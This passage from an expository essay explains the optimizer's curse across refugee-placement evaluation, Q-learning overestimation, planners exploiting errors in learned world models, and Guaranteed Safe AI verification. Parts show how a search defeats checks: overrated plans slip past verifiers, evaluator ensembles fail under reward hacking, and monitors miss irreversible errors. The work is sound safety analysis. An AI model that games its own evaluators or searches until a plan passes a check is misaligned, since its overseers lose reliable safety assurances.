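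The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. If five more people in town B had happened to find a job, the estimate would have risen by five percentage points. The noise gets worse when there are more places to choose from. If the agency had spread 1,000 refugees evenly over 43 towns, only about 23 of them would be in the town the new policy would have assigned them. With an employment rate of 34%, a 95% confidence interval based on 23 people extends about 19 percentage points in each direction.

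*Augmented* inverse probability weighting reduces the noise by starting from a model's predictions and using the matching records only to correct them:

estimate = average of [prediction for the policy's choice + (outcome − prediction)/probability]

The second term is zero for everyone whose placement doesn't match the policy. If the probabilities are right, this term removes the model's bias on average, even when the model is bad. But a worse model makes larger errors, and multiplying them makes the estimate noisier.

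Bastani and her coauthors think the danger is greatest with medium-sized data sets, which are large enough to produce a model that looks accurate but too small for weighting to give a precise estimate. The model's estimate is then precise but may be biased, and the unbiased estimate from weighting is too imprecise to check it against. The refugee study, with roughly 30,000 records, falls in this range.

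### The reply from the refugee-matching team

Bastani and her coauthors sent their criticism to the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by applying both kinds of weighting to real American placements. They describe these placements as close to random, based on the data and conversations with the resettlement agency. About 34% of the refugees had found work. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

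| Models and data | Model-based | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| The same, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer models and data | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| The same, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

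In the pooled versions, the policy treats all locations with less than 1% of past placements as a single location and assigns people among them at random. Pooling gives up some possible gain but avoids the largest weights.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results. The weighted estimates are sometimes above the model's figure and sometimes below it, as one would expect if the model were about right. The gain seems unlikely to be as illusory as the one in the simulation.

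The test is too noisy to establish much more than that. If the true gain in the first row were 6 points, the model's estimate would be more than twice as large, yet both confidence intervals would still include 6. Across all ten versions of the analysis, inverse probability weighting gives gains from 1.6 to 20.7 points, while the model-based gains range from 6.5 to 13.2. The ten versions use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate studies would be.

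The team suggests that its models may have shown no bias because they were regularized. If regularization flattens the predicted differences between locations, the models may even understate the gain from a good match. The newer models are also Bayesian, so if the prior is right, the chosen matches should do as well as predicted, on average.

This is plausible, but the ridge example shows that regularization can also have the opposite effect. If a small location's own model gives predictions that vary less from person to person than those for large locations, people with poor prospects will appear to do better there. The team's newer analysis fits one joint model to the small locations, which may reduce this effect.

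A randomized trial would avoid these difficulties. Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland began one in 2020, in which about half of the asylum seekers receive a placement recommendation from the algorithm. The difference in employment between the two groups measures the benefit directly, without a model or weights. But the Swiss measure employment after three years, and the researchers were still waiting for the results in November 2023.

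### Choosing a policy that one can test

Another approach is to consider the later significance test when choosing the policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, look for policies with both a large expected gain and a good chance of passing a significance test based on inverse probability weighting. These policies assign each person probabilities instead of a fixed decision. They change those probabilities most when the predicted benefit is large compared with the noise in the outcome, and otherwise stay close to past practice.

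The policy most likely to pass the test is one that is very likely to make a small improvement. Beyond that point, policies with larger expected gains have less certain results. An agency would therefore have to give up some of the predicted benefit to show that the policy works. The method also relies on predictions to find the policy, so a poor model can still lead to a poor choice, though the final test would probably expose it.

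### Analytic corrections and what they assume

Sometimes an analyst can calculate the bias and correct for it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) develops a method of the same name that does this for decisions that minimize an average cost. Suppose a shop's daily cost is the square of the gap between its order and that day's demand. The shop has 20 days of records and orders the average demand over those days, because that order would have cost least. If demand has a standard deviation of 10, the expected average cost over the recorded days is 95, but the expected cost on a new day is 105.

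The recorded cost is too low because each day influences the order that it then helps to evaluate. An unusually busy day raises the order and so reduces its own cost. The correction measures this influence:

corrected cost = average recorded cost − (1/n) × average of [gradient × influence]

The gradient is how fast a day's cost changes as the order rises, and the influence is how strongly that day's demand pulls the order towards it. For the shop, their product averages −190, so the correction adds 190/20 = 9.5 and brings the expected figure to 104.5. The remaining error is small and shrinks faster than the correction as the number of days grows. The Akaike Information Criterion, a score for comparing statistical models, is a special case in which the correction is the number of fitted parameters divided by n.

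Iyengar and colleagues used the criterion to choose how tightly to restrict the portfolio in one set of 200 simulated investment problems. It picked the best setting 65% of the time, compared with 6% for the uncorrected figures. Cross-validation, which repeats sample splitting many times, picked it 63% of the time but took about ten times as much computation.

The criterion requires a known cost function and decision procedure, and costs that change smoothly with the decision. The expected cost must also curve around the best decision, so problems where the cost is linear in the decision, such as refugee assignment, are ruled out unless the analyst smooths them first. Models with very many parameters are also difficult, because the estimates of influence become unreliable.

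Once the shop knows a day's demand, it can calculate what any order would have cost that day, whereas the resettlement agency sees each refugee's outcome in only one town and has to predict the others. The criterion corrects for choosing and evaluating with the same records, but it can't correct a wrong prediction about a town where the refugee never lived.

According to Bastani and her coauthors, most analytic corrections assume in some form that the predictions are unbiased before selection. This assumption holds when a firm shows a few web pages to random visitors, since each page's average is an unbiased estimate of its value, but it generally doesn't hold when a fitted model tailors the decision to each visitor.

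## How planners exploit errors in a learned world model

The refugee-matching model predicts the result of one placement per person, whereas a planner chooses a sequence of actions, and the world model bases each prediction on the one before. The planner can also search far more widely than a company comparing projects, because trying another sequence takes only computing time.

### One planning loop

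Many recent world models are *latent*, which means they predict a compressed description of the next camera image and not the image itself. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result resembles it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested a common planner, the *cross-entropy method*, which works as follows:

1. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions.
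2. Predict in the world model where each sequence leads.
3. Give each sequence a *predicted cost*, the distance between its predicted result and the goal.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, fit a bell curve to them, and draw the next 300 from it. Repeat for 30 rounds.
5. Carry out the average of the last 30 sequences, either in full or only its first few actions before planning again.

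A sequence can survive step 4 because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. In the first round, this selection on error is the ordinary optimizer's curse. But the planner draws its next candidates around the survivors, so it can move round by round into a region where the model is badly wrong. If it kept drawing from the same distribution instead, the largest error would grow only slowly with the number of draws.

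Suppose a robot's world model is trained on pushes with strengths between 0 and 3, where the value of a push is always ten times its strength. The model predicts that this pattern continues above 3, but stronger pushes tip the object over, and each unit above 3 lowers the true value by 10. If the planner only considers pushes within the range of the data, it picks one near 3, where the predicted and true values are both close to 30. If it refines its best candidates, it soon tries strengths of 4, 5 and 6, and the predicted value rises to 60 while the true value falls to zero.

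Some planners refine a plan by following the slope of the predicted cost instead of drawing samples. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, point out that this slope is the slope of the true cost plus the slope of the model's error. Even a small error that changes sharply with the actions can therefore mislead this kind of search.

### Q-learning and its feedback loop

Researchers first studied the sequential form of the problem in *Q-learning*, an older method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Q-learning needs no world model. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and it moves this estimate towards a target:

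target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. When the estimates are noisy, this maximum is too high on average. *Finite-Time Analysis for Double Q-learning* (2020) cites Smith and Winkler's paper for this bias.

The overestimate then becomes part of the target for the previous state. Suppose every action in a long chain of states is worth zero, each state offers ten actions, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. In the last state, the highest estimate averages 1.54. If γ is 0.9, the estimates one state earlier start out 1.39 too high, and taking the highest adds another 1.54, for a total of 2.93. The overestimate grows to 4.17 one state before that and approaches 15.4 far from the end.

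*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that overestimation does not require random errors. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but the squared errors average C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high.

Hado van Hasselt's *double Q-learning* (2010) is a form of sample splitting. It keeps two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and updates them with different experiences. To update Q_A, it uses Q_A to choose the best action in the next state but takes that action's value from Q_B.

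Double estimation removes the upward bias but can make the estimate too low. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the single maximum averages 1.20. The double estimate averages 0.76, because Q_A chooses the worse action 24% of the time. The 2015 paper adapted the idea to neural networks as Double DQN, in which one network chooses and an older copy of it evaluates. The two copies share many errors, and according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double DQN removes only part of the bias.

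Some current planners, such as TD-MPC2, also rely on learned values. TD-MPC2 searches a few steps ahead in a world model and adds a learned value for everything after that. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that TD-MPC2 still overestimated these values. The overestimate was 15% for a simulated hopping robot with four controls, 231% for a dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61.

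Lin and colleagues attribute the overestimation to a mismatch between the policy being evaluated and the planner that collects the data. The learned value describes a simple policy that acts without searching, but the planner chooses the actions that the program tries. If the simple policy would move toward an overrated state and the planner avoids it, the program never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Their remedy keeps the simple policy close to the planner's past actions, and it improved performance most on the humanoid tasks. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) extends this method with an ensemble of value estimates and modified learning targets.

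Learned values can also be underestimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that TD-MPC2's values were too low for the actions of a much stronger policy, apparently because the training data contained few such good actions.

### When predicted results improve and real ones do not

*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner takes advantage of errors in the world model itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies, unless the model ranks all of them correctly or gives them all the same value. The theorem doesn't give the size of a planner's loss, which has to be measured in experiments.

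Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a door into another room, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The table shows the share of problems solved without replanning.

| Task | Best round of the first 30 | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 28% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 64% |
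| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 75% |

Over the first 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200, but on Wall, the true cost started to rise after round 11.

The first column makes the results look slightly better than they are, because the best round was chosen after seeing the results. When the researchers chose the stopping round on separate problems, the advantage on TwoRoom disappeared, but those on Wall and Cube remained. Their main measure is the share of problems solved in at least one round that the final plan fails to solve. It also needs caution, because the final plan would fail some of these problems by chance even if later plans were no worse on average. This share was between 14% and 68% in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner.

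Wall is also unusual because the agent in its training images moved twice as far as the recorded positions indicated. The planner exploited the resulting error by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the same planner solved 82% of the problems. The original model's prediction error on held-out data was normal, so the usual check had missed the fault.

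Liu and colleagues tested a gradient-based planner on a four-legged robot in a maze and found that its plans stopped improving but did not get much worse. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps of refinement and was 23.4 after 90 steps. Meanwhile, the disappointment, which is the gap between true and predicted error, grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

The researchers then gave the same model eight candidates at a time from three sources and carried out all of them from identical starting points. One source was learned proposals from a separate network, trained to suggest actions that lead from one recorded state to another.

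| Source of candidates | Correlation between predicted and true ranking | How often the model picked the best | True error of its pick | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of a long search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best candidate 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were useless for comparing the results of its own search. The scores were informative about recorded actions, but the researchers had selected those actions without regard to the current goal. The recorded actions the model picked ended further from the goal than its picks from the other two sources.

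Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found a similar pattern with sampling planners. On two of their tasks, the model's top choice among first-round candidates fell short of the best candidate by 31% to 39% as much as a random choice would. Among last-round candidates, the figure was about 60%, because the search had already removed the bad candidates that were easy for the model to identify. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did by round 20.

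### How far ahead to look

Errors can accumulate over a sequence. If each step adds an error of up to 0.1 to the predicted state, and earlier errors neither grow nor fade, the state can be off by 0.1 after one step, 0.2 after two, and so on. Summed across steps, these errors can total 1.5 over 5 steps and 21 over 20. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound of this kind, in which the error in total reward grows with the square of the horizon.

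The bound describes a bad case. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that predicted returns exceeded actual returns by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Much of this excess came from a value estimate designed to be optimistic. A planner that combined gradient-based optimization with sampling was no more optimistic than one that used sampling alone.

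A longer horizon can also help a great deal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested simulated robot arms on goals that usually lay well beyond the five steps their planner looked ahead. With a single plan, the planner succeeded in 23% of episodes, which rose to 47% when its predictions extended as far as the goal.

The short horizon would have been a problem even with a perfect model. With the real simulator making the predictions, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Reaching a distant goal often requires a detour, and a five-step prediction may cover only the part that leads away from the goal. *IMWM* (2026) also replaced a learned model with the true dynamics and found little improvement, because the planner's limited search failed to find good sequences. A failed plan is therefore weak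 evidence of model exploitation unless someone also compares its predicted and true results.

Short horizons are a standard defense against model errors in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a program learns from recorded data and cannot try anything out. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods failed completely on most of the test tasks when given the true dynamics in place of the learned model. They failed because some states appeared only at the very end of the short predicted sequences. The program used the values of these states as targets but never updated them, so overestimates there spread to the values of other states, as in Q-learning.

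In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) instead predicted 64 to 512 steps ahead. Longer predictions give predicted rewards more weight in the target and the learned value at the end less. If later rewards count 1% less per step, that final value has a weight of 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The method stops a predicted sequence early if the model becomes too uncertain. It matched leading cautious methods over 33 data sets and set new records on seven, while its short-horizon versions failed because of overestimation.

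### What the usual defenses achieve

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. PETS, a 2018 planner that *Second Thoughts* (2026) describes, samples its predictions from such a group, so a plan has to do well across several models. Other methods subtract a penalty:

penalized value = predicted value − λ × disagreement

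If λ is 1, a plan with a predicted value of 10 and a disagreement of 4 scores 6, which is lower than the 7.5 for a plan with a predicted value of 8 and a disagreement of 0.5. The penalty can't detect a mistake that all the models share, and it can rule out good options. Ni and colleagues give the example of two slot machines. The data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the program never tries the other machine, however good it is.

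Tian and colleagues compared several defenses on the same problems, again without replanning:

| Change to the planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

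Limiting each action to the range helped little on Cube, where only 3% of actions had fallen outside it. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

In the researchers' own method, the *round-trip check*, a small second network estimates which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalizes sequences whose planned actions don't match these estimates. The check raised success in all seven combinations that had lost many solved problems, though two of the gains were not statistically significant. It can do harm where nothing needs fixing. With one model for Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, success fell from 67% to 52%.

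A planner can also stay near the training data by starting from learned proposals. When Liu and colleagues picked whichever of 100 proposals scored best under the model, the true error was 20.2, lower than at any stage they measured in the long search. A second version refines proposals for a few steps but penalizes distance from the original proposal.

Replanning after every few actions lets the planner start again from the state it actually reached. In Zhang and Li's experiments with a wide search, replanning raised success from 77% to 91% in a maze where the agent steers a ball, but only from 67% to 68% on Push-T. In the robot-arm experiments with distant goals, it raised success from 23% to 30%. Replanning corrects the consequences of a bad prediction, but the next search uses the same model and can exploit the same error again. On Cube, adding the round-trip check to replanning raised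 success from 70% to 81%.

### When more search keeps helping

Zhang and Li also report the clearest recent gains from a larger search. They compared a search of 5 rounds of 64 candidates with one of 30 rounds of 300, using two released models and one plan per problem.

| Task and model | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Ball maze, JEPA-WM | 62% | 77% |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 13% | 67% |
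| Push-T, DINO-WM | 17% | 62% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 27% | 74% |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 16% | 65% |

The small search often found no successful sequence. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, its final candidates included a successful one in only 26% of episodes, compared with 69% for the large search. More search therefore helped, even though the model's final choice after the large search was no better than a random pick from the last round.

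These results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues. Only two search sizes were tested, so success may have peaked somewhere in between, and a planner that has barely started has much more to gain from more searching than one at round 11. On Push-T, Tian and colleagues also found that few solved problems were lost later. The two teams got very different results for DINO-WM on Wall, but they used different released versions of the model, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

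MuZero, which mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known success of planning with a learned model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), a network trained on Ms. Pacman with 50 simulated continuations per move consistently scored better with search than without. MuZero also played Go better when it searched more during play.

MuZero has two protections that a planner with a fixed model and random candidates lacks. It trains on the results of its own searches, so if it overrates a move and plays it, the outcome enters its training data. It also has a *policy prior*, a network that predicts which moves the search will favor and directs the search towards them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the learned model was most accurate for the actions MuZero was most likely to take. Without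 the prior's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout.

Even with these protections, more search helped only up to a point. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested trained MuZero programs with up to 625 simulations per move. Search at the normal budget, which was 10 to 50 simulations in most tasks, beat no search by about 7 percentage points. At 625, the typical score was about 5 points lower than at the normal budget, although two tasks improved slightly. In unfamiliar mazes, performance started to fall after 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with a perfect simulator. Because the simulator's predictions were exact, errors in the learned values or the prior must have caused that later decline.

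Searching over a few good proposals may be enough to improve performance. Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to choose among eight actions suggested by a separate robot-control model, and the success rate rose from 65% to 77% over 16 tasks. But *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) reports that a learned selector on another robot system did 1.66 percentage points worse than a random choice. In 82% of the situations tested, all the candidates led to the same outcome, and even a selector given the results in advance would have gained only 1.4 points.

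## Which lessons carry over from project selection to planning

Smith and Winkler proved that a chooser who takes the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, but their proof relies on two conditions that planning often doesn't meet. The estimate of the truly best option has to be right on average, and the chooser has to have compared that option with the others. A company that appraises five projects meets the second condition because it compares them all, but a planner may never come across the best plan. Its world model may also be wrong about that plan in the same direction every time. If the model underestimates good plans, the planner can do better than predicted. However, a planner can also overestimate its chosen plan by far more than a company choosing from a list would.

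### How planning differs from choosing a project

A company usually lists its candidate projects before estimating their value, so estimation errors affect which project it chooses but not which projects are on the list. When a planner builds new candidates around the ones that scored well, the errors also affect which candidates are on the list. After enough rounds, nearly every candidate may be overrated, as in Liu and colleagues' maze experiment.

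Plans also share errors in a way that separate projects usually don't. Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse by either of two aisles, the planner compares 500 variants of each route, and all 1,000 plans are equally good. If each plan's estimate had an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate would be about 32 too high on average. If all the variants that use the same aisle instead share one such error, the highest estimate is only about 5.6 too high on average, as in a choice between two options. A correction based on the number of candidates would then be much too large.

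However, a company that doubts its first choice can turn to the runner-up, whose estimate has a separate error, while the robot's next 499 choices all depend on the same mistake about the aisle. A single mistake can mislead a planner. *World Action Planner* (2026) gives the example of a video world model that is accurate almost everywhere but wrongly predicts one contact between objects. This error can reverse the ranking of two plans.

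Companies can look up how comparable projects turned out and use the results as a prior. A planner's designers also have records, which are useful for routine plans. But a search often ends at an unusual plan. In the earlier pushing example, the planner soon tried pushes twice as strong as any in the records.

The consequences can also be worse in planning than in project selection. A disappointed company may still have picked its best project, and somebody thought even the worst one was worth proposing, whereas a planner can reach actions that nobody proposed. If the robot could push with a strength of 8, the model would predict a value of 80 for that push, but its true value would be −20. A push with a strength of 3 would have a true value of 30.

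Average disappointment is a poor measure of this kind of harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a planner can meet a target for average cost and still allow a few severe accidents. Suppose a plan earns 10 points 99% of the time and loses 500 the other 1%, so its true value is 4.9. A model that leaves out the accident values the plan at 10, which is an overestimate of only 5.1.

Finally, a planner has no rivals and pays no price, so the only part of a rational bidder's discount that applies to planning is the correction for the overestimate. In the four-bidder auction example, that correction was $18 of the $30 discount. Arco's 30% rule also included the strategic margin, so planners can't simply use the same figure.

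### What each remedy needs

Bidding a fixed fraction of every estimate helped oil companies because it lowered the price they paid, but a planner that multiplies every predicted value by 0.3 still picks the same plan. The discount matters only if the planner can also decline to act, and even then it may do more harm than good. If staying put is worth 10, the discount rules out the ordinary push worth 30, whose score falls to 9, but still allows the harmful push, whose score falls from 80 to 24.

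A careful bidder asks what a tract is worth if its own estimate turns out to be the highest. The equivalent question in planning is what a plan is worth given that a search of this length picked it. To calculate the answer, one has to know how the model's errors are distributed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study programs that pick the highest-scoring of K answers from a language model. Their result applies equally to plans. If the errors average zero, then

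average overestimate ≤ s × √(2 ln K)

where s measures the spread of the errors. The limit is 3.4s for 300 candidates and only 4.3s for the 9,000 that a 30-round search examines, which makes a long search look almost harmless. But when a search learns from earlier scores, the limit holds only if each new candidate's error still averages zero, with no greater spread, given everything the search has seen. A planner that closes in on overrated plans breaks this condition.

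Shrinkage can change which plan ranks first, but it requires knowing which predictions are noisier and by how much. Noise is usually measured by the disagreement within an ensemble of models. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested this measure on a simulated four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked the errors well (the rank correlation was 0.90 at 100 steps) but understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one ensemble standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors were normally distributed, an accurate measure would have captured 68%, and the errors were about 17 times as large as the ensemble implied.

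Shrinkage hardly corrects anything when the stated error is that far below the real one. Suppose comparable plans are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the model predicts 100 for one plan with a stated error of 5. Shrinkage lowers the prediction to 97, but if the real error is 85, it should be lowered to 53. Singh partly fixed this by rescaling the stated errors, but a scaling factor fitted to recorded motion may not hold for plans found by a search.

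Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, penalize a choice for lack of data instead. They compare the planner with each fixed action it could have taken:

certified gain = predicted gain − ε × distance

Here ε is the model's typical error on held-out recordings. If the planner's action makes up a share p of the training recordings and the alternative a share q, the distance is √(1/p + 1/q), so it is larger when either action is rare. Suppose the predicted gain is 0.3 and ε is 0.05. If p is 50% and q is 40%, the distance is 2.1 and the certified gain is 0.19. If p is only 1% and q is still 40%, the distance is 10.1 and the certified gain is −0.21, so the data don't support the choice.

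In a simulated block-pushing task, the decisions that passed this check had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The setting was closer to project selection than most planning is, because the planner picked one action from a fixed set. Most long sequences of actions never occur in the recordings, so their distance would be infinite.

Asking a second team to value the chosen project works only if the two teams' errors are independent, which is hard to achieve with models. If two models have normally distributed errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, and the planner chooses a plan using only one of them, the other overestimates that plan by ρ times as much on average. Afrin and Shihab also give the formula J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) for how many independent models a group of J models is equivalent to.

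| Correlation between errors | Independent models that three models are worth | Second model's overestimate if the first is 20 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |

The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a combination of COVID-19 forecasting models had 66% of the error of a simple baseline, while the best single model had 67%. None of these papers studied world models, but world models trained on the same recordings have a similar reason to share mistakes, and Bastani and colleagues showed that fresh data may not help.

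Separate authors don't guarantee independence either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Agreement between models also can't rule out a shared error. Afrin and Shihab give a simple proof. If a plan's true value were 10 lower and every model's error were 10 higher, every score would stay the same, so the two cases can't be told apart from the scores. A second model also loses its value if the planner keeps searching until a plan passes that model's check. If each bad plan independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad plans passes is 64%.

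Trying out the chosen plan gives evidence that doesn't depend on the model. More simulated runs of the same plan can't replace a trial because, as Kim and colleagues note, they reduce random variation but not bias. Planners have a large advantage here, since a robot can repeat a push hundreds of times, while a company can't build a trial oil field. When a choice fails their check because the recordings contain too few examples, Kim and colleagues carry out the missing actions and retrain the model.

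Trials are much less useful against rare disasters, and some actions are too dangerous to try even once. If a plan succeeds in 300 trials out of 300, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical methods can't establish how reliable life-critical software is.

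Post-audits are also easier for planners. A planner's designers can record every prediction and compare it with the result within minutes, as *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* did for each executed plan. They can also run rejected plans in a simulator to measure regret, which companies usually can't do. Tian and colleagues suggest first testing a planner on about 50 separate problems, executing its plan after every round of search. If the plans get worse after a certain round, the designers can shorten the search. A company could also consider fewer projects, but it can't repeat the same choice to find out how many it should consider.

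The audit has to cover the plans the planner picks. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the robot simulator on new data, and all predicted motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But control programs trained in 13 of them failed when tested in a separate physics simulation.

An audit also gives an average, which doesn't identify the individual plans that will fail. Tian and colleagues tried to tell which later plans would fail on problems that a search had already solved. In pairs of one failing and one successful plan, the predicted cost identified the failing plan 51% of the time on the Wall task and 55% on Cube, hardly better than chance.

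### Verifying a plan against a world model

Some researchers want to prove that a plan is safe before a system carries it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a world model, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI's output meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not, "with respect to the world model".

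Such a proof doesn't show that the model is right about the chosen plan. The satisficer's curse still applies, with a proof as the threshold a plan must pass. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which only 10 are safe, and the model is right about all the safe plans and 99% of the unsafe ones. The verifier then approves the 10 safe plans and about 10 unsafe ones. Every proof is valid and the model is right about 99% of the plans, but about half of the approved plans are unsafe.

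Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about the model's accuracy by saying that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan with a proof covering n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps and about 90% for 100. The formula is correct if ε applies to the plan the planner picked, but an error rate measured on ordinary data may not apply to that plan. In the example, the model is wrong about 1% of all plans but 50% of the approved ones.

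*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for models learned from data, with the similar restriction that the data must come from the same system in the same environment. The controller is part of that system, so engineers who replace it with one that scores better in the model need new data.

A stronger reply is that the model can be inexact. Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it only needs to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, a model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact figure. If the model is sound for every plan the planner could produce, no search can find a plan that is safe in the model but unsafe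 in reality. The optimizer's curse can still inflate a plan's expected benefits, but it can't undermine the safety guarantee.

The drawback is that the verifier rejects many good plans. Ammann's example is a test that approves a virus as safe only if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

The main dispute is whether anyone can build such models for important problems. One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Another asked how anyone would build one for human psychology. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood areas such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues place trained black-box simulators, which many current planners use, near the bottom of their safety scale for world models.

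*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested a planner in a small software world. The planner scored 7.5 with a verified program as its model, the same as with the true environment, while simple rules without a model scored 5.0. When a language model predicted each next state instead, the planner scored 0, although unreadable replies may have caused some of the failures. The exact program had no errors for the planner to exploit, but such programs are much harder to write for the physical world.

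Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is less pressure to keep optimizing. A planner that stops at the first approved plan is less likely to exploit the model's errors than one that looks for the highest score. But the problem returns if the planner instead picks the cheapest approved plan, which may be cheap because it takes a risk that was left out of the model.

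The proposal's other safeguard is to watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system if they appear. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over safely during the next two or so steps. This shortens the time for which the model has to be right. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should also keep refining and checking their models as they act.

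The critic who used the word "risible" thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. However, no proof can rule out a mismatch between the model and the world, and monitoring addresses that weakness. It works only if the mismatch shows up while the backup can still recover. A monitor can detect a robot drifting off course, but if the model has misjudged an irreversible action, the harm itself may be the first sign of the error.
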